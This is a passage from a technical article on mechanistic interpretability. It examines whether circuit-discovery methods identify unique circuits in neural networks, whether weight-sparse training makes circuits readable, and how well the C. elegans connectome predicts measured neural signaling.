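- The method missed an AND gate that combines "x is positive" with "y is positive". The complex had no link between those two neurons, so the method never tested them together.
- It checks only whether a joint effect exists, without comparing it with the separate effects.
- Training did not clearly matter. In one design, five of the 12 complexes from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant.

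The number of tests also rises steeply with network size. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing pairs of neurons against a third would mean up to about 50 trillion ordered combinations.

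## Does the evidence single out one circuit?

When either of two inputs can produce an answer, one search may keep the first input and another may keep the second. Both circuits then pass the usual tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. If we know only that a + b = 5, for example, we can't identify a, because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

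Researchers already know a neural network's wiring and weights, so the usual remedy for this problem, collecting more data, may not help. If several circuits still qualify, the standards for accepting a circuit are too loose to choose between them.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test input.

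They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. A circuit can have several interpretations, because someone has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron computes x + y, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If activations of 1 and 2 both count as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but if only 2 counts, it is an AND gate. An interpretation was valid only if each neuron's state followed consistently from the states of the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

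Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out. The match is perfect if swapping values between inputs always changes the network's output as it would change the algorithm's. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are too low because the search skipped the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations but did not eliminate the ambiguity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

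These totals probably overstate how much the explanations differ, since two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that never affects the answer. But keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

### Alternatives in language models

Researchers can't list all the circuits in a language model, but they can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2 small with DiscoGP, which sets the edges it removes to zero. They added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. On the indirect-object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1% (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit). Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share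 about 46.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that we should expect such alternatives. Suppose 40 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the right name's lead. They form about 1.1 trillion subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 40. If we round the totals to the nearest 0.001, only about 40,000 are possible, so on average about 27 million subsets share each one. The proof assumes that the contributions add up roughly linearly. It also shows only that different subsets can give the same answer, not that the model uses them all.

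In the same study, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit found over 20 searches, yet a circuit of just those 11 edges produced the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them were enough to produce it 86.7% of the time. These three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

This head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of names they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it should attend equally to every token. It would then lower the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other name's, so the right name would score higher. If so, the three-edge circuit depends on how often each name appears, whereas in the full model this head attends mainly to the right name and lowers its score.

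Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Searches that banned all three found accurate circuits for each of the two name orders separately. This is weak evidence, because within one name order the right answer is always the first name, or always the second, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name is repeated. On the full task, searches with the same ban found no circuit above 80% accuracy, and removing all three edges from the earlier circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%.

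In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternatives within small groups of neurons. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases.

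Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to switch the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. Such pairs were more common when the right answer's lead was small. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results.

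The neurons' effects roughly added up, which explains this pattern simply. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can switch the answer, so the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7.5, switching the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The number of alternatives therefore depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

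### How much the analysis settings matter

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often reasonable choices of method would lead researchers to different conclusions. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst found a conflicting one. To find GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of search objective, ablation method, corrupted prompts, evaluation score, size threshold, prompt wording and random sample.

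About half the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit. A fixed rule summarized each circuit by which layers it mainly used and how many components it had. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different summaries 73.2% of the time. The most common summary (41.1%) was many components, mainly in early layers, followed by a few components, mainly in late layers (28.5%).

Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real about the model but still often disagreed about where the behavior takes place. Using the same evaluation score throughout reduced disagreement more than standardizing any other setting, but only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

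The choice of ablation can decide whether a group of neurons seems to matter. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a small model multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the model needed, not information about a particular country.

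Even arbitrary details can change which circuit a method finds. Chen and colleagues reran ACDC, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. When ACDC replaced edge values with corrupted ones, its circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. When it replaced them with zeros, its circuits averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every run. EAP also chose different edges when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts.

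### Different prompts, different circuits

Some of the variation between prompts may reflect real differences in how the model handles them. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this with 32 variants of four tasks in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Variants of a task might differ, for example, in whether they name two or three people, or in whether their sentences are active or passive. For each variant, they found a circuit with 5% of the model's edges and tested it on other variants.

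In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked about as well on the other's prompts as on its own. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. In one task, each prompt contained a list of the contents of several boxes, followed by a question about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a circuit faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

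The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Failure in only one direction is weaker evidence, because the harder variant may need everything the easier one needs and more.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the circuit faithfulness scores:

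| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for the mixture of addition and boxes tasks did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who thought of the mixture as one task would have had no reason to suspect that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

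### Noise around one mechanism, or several mechanisms?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that very different circuits can reflect the same computation. It used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of random words and must continue the sequence when it starts to repeat. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each of five sets of words, from rare to common, in five Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits from different sets overlapped by 37%, only slightly less than the 39% for repeated runs on the same set.

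The circuits were nonetheless largely interchangeable. Circuits from one run were on average 99% to 102% as accurate on data from another run with the same set of words. When the researchers added the edges found for only one set to the edges common to all five, accuracy on the other sets improved 81% to 97% as much as it did on that set. In all but the smallest model, edges found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by using only the common edges.

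To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and use a memorized table when given another. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a large difference, but they may miss subtler ones, such as the same edge carrying different information at different positions in the text.

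Many studies select edges but then keep every edge that leaves a selected component. This coarser test would have hidden how incomplete the common edges were. In Pythia-1.4b, it raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points, which made them look like a nearly complete circuit.

Mahale disagrees that circuits found under different settings are interchangeable, because the circuits got different prompts right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given their overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

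This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of Mahale's circuits barely worked. A third had only ten edges, and the lowest accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. Two circuits that both guess will agree only by chance, whatever the full model does. The highest accuracy was 95%, and agreement reached 92%, but when accuracy is that high, kappa depends on the few remaining mistakes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits in all but the smallest model kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of examples.

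The prompt-variant results challenge the one-mechanism view more strongly, because some circuits that work on one form of a task fail on another. But the two findings are compatible. Replacing common words with rare ones may leave the computation unchanged, while asking about the eighth item instead of the first may change it. Overlap is a poor guide in both cases. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 54% for pairs whose circuits worked in both directions and 55% for pairs whose circuits worked in only one.

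Chen and colleagues propose a third possibility, that the model runs several mechanisms for the same task at once. Their results make it unlikely that the two circuits with 4.1% overlap are independent routes. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. An independent route should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

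### Would stricter tests leave only one circuit?

Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's behavior reduces the number of alternatives. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to prefer the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. If so, the stricter test gives more consistent circuits but a less specific explanation.

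Too many requirements could also leave no acceptable circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* requires circuits to stay much the same from prompt to prompt but differ between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs met the first requirement but not the second. Ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks but varied too much from prompt to prompt.

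### Distributions and equivalence classes

Another approach is to report several circuits instead of one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches and keeping only the edges that most of them find. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

However, voting on each edge separately can lose information. Suppose either edge x or edge y is enough to produce an answer, and each search keeps one of them at random. With three searches, a rule that keeps only edges found in every search has a 75% chance of dropping both. A majority vote would keep one and wrongly suggest that the other doesn't matter. A probability distribution over whole circuits would show that each search keeps exactly one of the two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists Bayesian circuit discovery, which could estimate such a distribution, as future work.

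If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, averaging over them is a mistake. Rai and colleagues instead group prompts by which edges seem important for each, then search for a circuit in each group. The grouping cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. Within a task, it worked best for the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed in both directions. Four of those pairs showed a clear division, with different circuits explaining different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

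Researchers can also group explanations into equivalence classes, which treat different circuits as the same if they carry out the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva test whether two models belong together without having to identify the algorithm:

1. Make a variant of the first model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
2. Check whether the first model's activations are more similar to the variant's or to the second model's.
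3. Repeat this with other variants, and with the two models' roles reversed.

If both models use the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer match about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks that used six known algorithms to decide whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. On the indirect-object task, the score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. The method is a promising way to compare models, but it starts from a circuit, so when several circuits fit, the choice of circuit affects which variants the method creates.

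Méloux and colleagues point out that some purposes don't require a unique explanation. If the goal is to predict or control a model's behavior, any explanation that reliably helps us do that may be good enough.

Mahale proposes that companies making an official record of how a system works list all the defensible analysis settings and report what share of them support the most common conclusion. Even the loosest standard Mahale considered requires 80% agreement. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, agreement fell short of that, at 41.1% for the main statement and 72.9% for the simplest one, which had only two possible versions.

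## Can a network be trained so that its wiring shows its circuits?

An ordinary transformer's wiring rules out few possible circuits, so some researchers have trained networks in which most weights are exactly zero. They can then see from the weights that most pairs of components have no direct connection. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

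### Training with most weights at zero

After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and steadily reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. By the end, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again, because training still calculated an update for it, and a large enough update put it back among the largest.

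The zeros rule out most direct connections. Suppose one neuron writes to 4 of the residual stream's 2,048 coordinates, or channels, and a later neuron reads from 4. If both sets are chosen at random, the chance that they share a channel is about 0.8%. For the other 99.2% of pairs, the virtual weight is exactly zero. In a dense model, almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, and many of these weights are interference between unrelated features.

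The zero weights rule out much less indirect influence than direct influence. If each neuron feeds 20 others, a signal can reach up to 400 neurons in two steps and 8,000 in three. Channels also affect one another without a weight between them, because the model rescales the whole stream and, at many points, keeps only the largest quarter of the activations.

### Finding and testing a circuit

Gao and colleagues use a very fine-grained graph. Each node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each edge is a single nonzero weight.

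They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of code. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes and replaced the activation of each removed node with its average over the training data. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

This procedure tests whether a circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, the researchers ablated its nodes and left the rest of the model intact. This ablation severely damaged performance.

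The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference arises because weights of zero don't count as edges. Ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model, but only about 10 if nine-tenths of the weights are zero.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on small models trained on English stories, but counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Sparse training therefore seems to produce smaller circuits, though the factor of 16 may not apply to other tasks or ways of counting.

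### A circuit for closing quotation marks

The clearest published circuit chooses between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of a Python string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which appear to work as follows:

1. The embedding of an opening single quote activates one residual channel, and that of a double quote activates another.
2. Four edges carry these two channels into two neurons in the first MLP. One neuron detects either kind of quote. The other distinguishes them, with a positive signal for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes.
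3. Two edges carry the neurons' outputs to two new residual channels.
4. Two edges carry these channels into an attention head in layer 10. The head uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value.
5. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. One edge writes the result to a channel that favors the matching closing quote.

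Gao and colleagues checked the claim about the query by fixing the query at a constant value on ordinary training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147 nats.

The two neurons, the query-key channel, and the value channel have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. A researcher could inspect the other 32 by hand. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, a single neuron has 4,096 edges.

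Other circuits are harder to read from the wiring. One averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

However, this circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model averages over the text, a long list should dilute the signal. Two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens, but only 0.01 over 200. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's accuracy on its original prompts, because the researchers tested the full model on new inputs.

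### Can people understand the individual weights?

Circuits cover only the tasks researchers choose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled individual nonzero MLP weights and looked for a short rule for when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules for recognizing such places. For example, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

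They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. These are the shares of weights whose rules passed reliably on new text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense), general text | 0.4% |

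The comparison between the two story models is the fairest, because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparse training clearly helped, but about 90% of the sparse story model's nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The zeros scattered through a sparse model's weights make these units hard to use, and the researchers expect sparse models to remain less efficient even on specially designed hardware.

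With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves predictions. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data improved predictions but generally enlarged the circuits.

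### Bridges to a dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way around this problem. Gao and colleagues tried this with bridges, which are learned maps between the residual streams of a dense model and a sparse one. Before each attention or MLP layer, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. Both maps are linear, except that the encoder keeps only the largest values.

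They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, with three goals besides ordinary text prediction:

- Each bridge should accurately convert one model's activations into the other's.
- If a calculation starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one, it should give the dense model's prediction.
- The same should hold for a calculation that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

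Two four-layer models each have four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model each layer comes from. Training covered only combinations that switch from one model to the other once.

To test the bridges, the researchers chose a sparse-model channel that represents the type of quote. They measured how its activation differed between single and double quotes, used a bridge to convert this difference, and added the result to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel for lines of code that should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

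These results show that the bridge can find directions in the dense model that affect its answers in the expected way, but the dense model may compute those directions with a different circuit. The bridges match the two models' activations at points between layers, so within a layer, hundreds of dense neurons could compute what two sparse neurons do. The evidence is also preliminary, since it comes from two channels that the researchers picked by hand.

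### Making an existing model sparse

Later methods modify a trained dense model directly. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix W with a product AB, where A and B contain many zeros. Each unit between A and B reads from only some of the inputs and writes to only some of the outputs, and researchers can ablate it separately.

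One experiment replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch. Each model had 26.77 million nonzero weights in these matrices.

| Method | Training text (million tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factored matrices | 4.19 | 3.90 |
| Factored matrices, then fine-tuning | 20.6 | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 | 3.45 |

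The savings are large only if a dense model already exists, because the token counts leave out GPT-2's original training. The fine-tuned version also gave better circuits on two of four tasks. On indirect objects and Python documentation, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch did almost no damage or improved the score, so those circuits were not necessary. But this was a weak test of OpenAI's approach, because about 32% of the weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues did not limit the number of active units.

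In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made attention sparse instead of the weights. For each pair of tokens, they added a gate that either passes information or blocks it completely, then fine-tuned the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss near a target. In OLMo-7B, this left 0.44% of attention connections open and raised the loss from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across several tasks, circuits in the sparse versions of OLMo-7B and GPT-2 had 5 to 97 times fewer edges than circuits in the original models.

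This method works on much larger models, but the connections that remain depend on the prompt, so nobody can read them from the weight file. The new model, like Yan and colleagues' fine-tuned version, may solve a task differently from the original.

Removing most of a network's weights isn't always enough to simplify its circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and retrained them to recover accuracy. In the main model, circuits for recognizing one class of image used about 15% of the nodes before pruning and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more after pruning with the main method. The circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole model did. This doesn't contradict the language-model results, since the models and methods differ.

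### Penalizing long connections

Brain-Inspired Modular Training, an earlier method, makes connections costly according to their length. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in space and added this penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ d|w|,

where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 costs 0.5λ over a distance of 1 and 1.5λ over a distance of 3. During training, the method also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens strong connections. A swap moves each neuron's weights with it, so the network's output stays the same.

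In one test, a network trained to calculate two formulas from different inputs split into two visibly separate parts, one for each formula. This kind of training reduced accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on another formula rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

The penalty makes weights small without forcing them to exactly zero. Liu and colleagues draw every connection with a thickness proportional to its weight, so many are too thin to see. A gap in the drawing therefore doesn't rule out a connection, whereas a zero weight in OpenAI's models does. The separate parts can also depend on one another. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 had three parts, and removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

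### Is the small circuit the only one?

Sparse weights reduce the number of possible circuits but do not make the circuit identifiable. Drori showed this with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in each prompt had opposite genders, so the right pronoun could be found either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

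Drori ran the search 100 times on one sparse model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss used the second rule and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model chose correctly on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied on that rule. Adding such prompts to the search would probably have ruled out these circuits, but researchers won't always know which prompts to add.

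The search can even produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do. Drori searched for a circuit that predicts "when" after sentences about women and "is" after sentences about men. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, whereas choosing the correct pronoun took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

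Rescaling accounts for part of self-repair. It also makes such circuits easier to build, because it amplifies the nodes that remain. When Drori held the scale at its original value, circuits became much larger. These larger circuits generalized better in one model but worse in another, so holding the scale constant does not solve the problem alone.

These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. Drori also replaced removed activations with zeros, while OpenAI replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. But OpenAI's bracket circuit also had an alternative, because two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal. The researchers removed one and strengthened the other to simplify their account.

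A reply to Drori's post proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to ablate. A circuit that works only when all those nodes are ablated would fail this test, even if it is small and easy to read.

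## How well does a brain's wiring predict how signals spread?

Nervous systems have much sparser wiring than ordinary transformers. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, 188 of them in its head. Biologists have used electron microscope images to map its connectome, the physical connections between its neurons. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) counts 3,250 direct connections among the head neurons. These neurons form 17,578 pairs, so at least 81% of pairs have no direct connection in either direction. In the standard graph of GPT-2 small, the figure is 6%.

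The worm's wiring does much less to rule out indirect influence. Each head neuron connects to about 17 others on average, so a signal could reach up to about 300 neurons in two steps, more than the head contains. Signals can also travel in loops.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues compared this wiring with the measured effects of neurons on each other. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a laser and fluoresce when active. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the others. Using 113 worms, they measured the effect of one neuron on another for 23,433 ordered pairs, about two-thirds of all such pairs in the head.

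A pair counted as functionally connected only if the second neuron responded so strongly and consistently that chance was an unlikely explanation, after correcting for the number of pairs tested. Of the pairs tested, 1,310 (6%) passed. A separate test identified pairs that reliably showed no response. Many pairs passed neither test, so the 6% is a lower limit. The method also misses weak responses, and it can detect inhibition only in neurons that are already active.

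The wiring helped predict the results. Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to respond than other pairs, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between two neurons grew longer. Some specific predictions also succeeded. For example, gene expression had suggested that SAAD neurons inhibit the OLL sensory neurons they connect to, and activating one SAAD neuron did reduce activity in an OLL neuron. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

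Functionally connected neurons were on average 2.1 steps apart by the shortest route, so many of them have no direct connection, and their signals must travel through other neurons or outside the wiring. The average is weaker evidence about how far signals typically travel, because pairs of neurons in a random network with the same number of neurons and connections would also be about 2.1 steps apart.

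### Predicting the responses from the connectome

The number of synapses between two neurons describes only their direct connection, while the measured responses include signals arriving by every route. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from synapse counts, estimated from gene expression whether it excites or inhibits, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and recorded the voltage changes in the others.

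Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Over all pairs, however, R² was below zero, which means the predictions had a larger total squared error than guessing the average response every time. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average.

R² can be negative because the researchers could multiply all the predictions by one number but could not add a constant. Suppose the predictions for three pairs are 1, 2 and 3, and the measured responses are 3, 2 and 1. The best multiplier is about 0.71, which leaves a total squared error of about 6.9. Guessing the average response, 2, for every pair leaves a total squared error of 2, so R² is 1 − 6.9/2, or about −2.4.

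The simulation may have fit the measurements poorly because its connections had the wrong strengths and signs. To test this, the researchers chose the strengths and signs that best matched the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor. This suggests that wrong strengths and signs were only part of the problem, although the fitting also relied on simplifying assumptions.

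### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also influence one another without a synapse, through routes that a connectome doesn't show. They release chemicals such as neuropeptides, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid and affect any neuron with the right receptor.

Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other transmitters in this way. A smaller share of neuron pairs responded in the mutants. The mutants' responses matched the connectome somewhat better than those of normal worms, but still poorly.

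The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few outgoing connections, all weak. In normal worms, activating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps, and each route depends on a synapse with a single point of contact that appears in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces.

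In a wider search, 53 pairs of neurons were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably unresponsive in the mutants. That is about 4% of the 1,310 functional connections, but the true share could be much higher. With only 18 mutants, many pairs probably lacked enough data to pass the test for no response. The search would also miss any pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them.

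### A much better fit from the same wiring

A later analysis of the stimulation data reached a more favorable conclusion about the connectome. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), from the same laboratory, fitted a linear model in which one neuron could directly influence another only where the connectome has a synapse. The model's correlation with responses in worms left out of the fitting was 92% of the correlation between responses in different groups of worms. For example, if two groups' responses had a correlation of 0.5, the model's predictions would have a correlation of 0.46 with new responses.

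The model also accounted for responses between neurons with no direct connection. If neuron A affects B with a weight of 0.5 and B affects C with a weight of 0.4, stimulating A changes C by 0.2 two steps later.

Two comparisons suggest that the wiring itself matters. Models with the same number of connections, but shuffled, performed much worse, and adding connections beyond the connectome did not improve the predictions. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), Andrew Leifer, who led both the atlas project and the later analysis, concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires."

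The 92% and the earlier negative R² are not on the same scale, because R² counts random variation between worms as error and the later score allows for it. The later model also learned its connection strengths from stimulation data, so its success doesn't show that the connectome alone is enough to predict the responses.

It also doesn't contradict the mutant experiment. Fitting a model can strengthen a weak wired route until it reproduces the effect of a signal that actually travels outside the synapses, and variation between worms can hide the difference. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter that signaling outside synapses may be very important for individual connections even if it accounts for little overall. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, suggested testing the model on a better-understood part of the worm, such as its sensory system.

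### Do modules and hubs carry over?

Even if individual responses are hard to predict, the connectome might still show which neurons work together and which are most influential. Dvali and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that sorted neurons into groups with similar patterns of connection. It found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the measured signals. The two groupings had little in common, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings.

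The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, were the clear exception. They have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, and they formed a distinct group in both networks. But even they exchanged more signals with other groups than expected from the wiring.

A neuron's number of wired connections also correlated only weakly (0.22) with its number of functional ones. Only one left-right pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, was among the most highly connected in both networks. Dvali and colleagues point out that a neuron with many outgoing connections might have a strong influence because it reaches many others, or a weak one because its signal is diluted.

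Uneven measurement may explain part of the mismatch between wiring and functional connections. A neuron's number of functional connections correlated at 0.71 with how often the researchers had measured it, far more strongly than with its wiring. They found that the most highly connected neurons had more functional connections than measurement frequency could explain, but uneven measurement could still hide a link with wiring among the other neurons.

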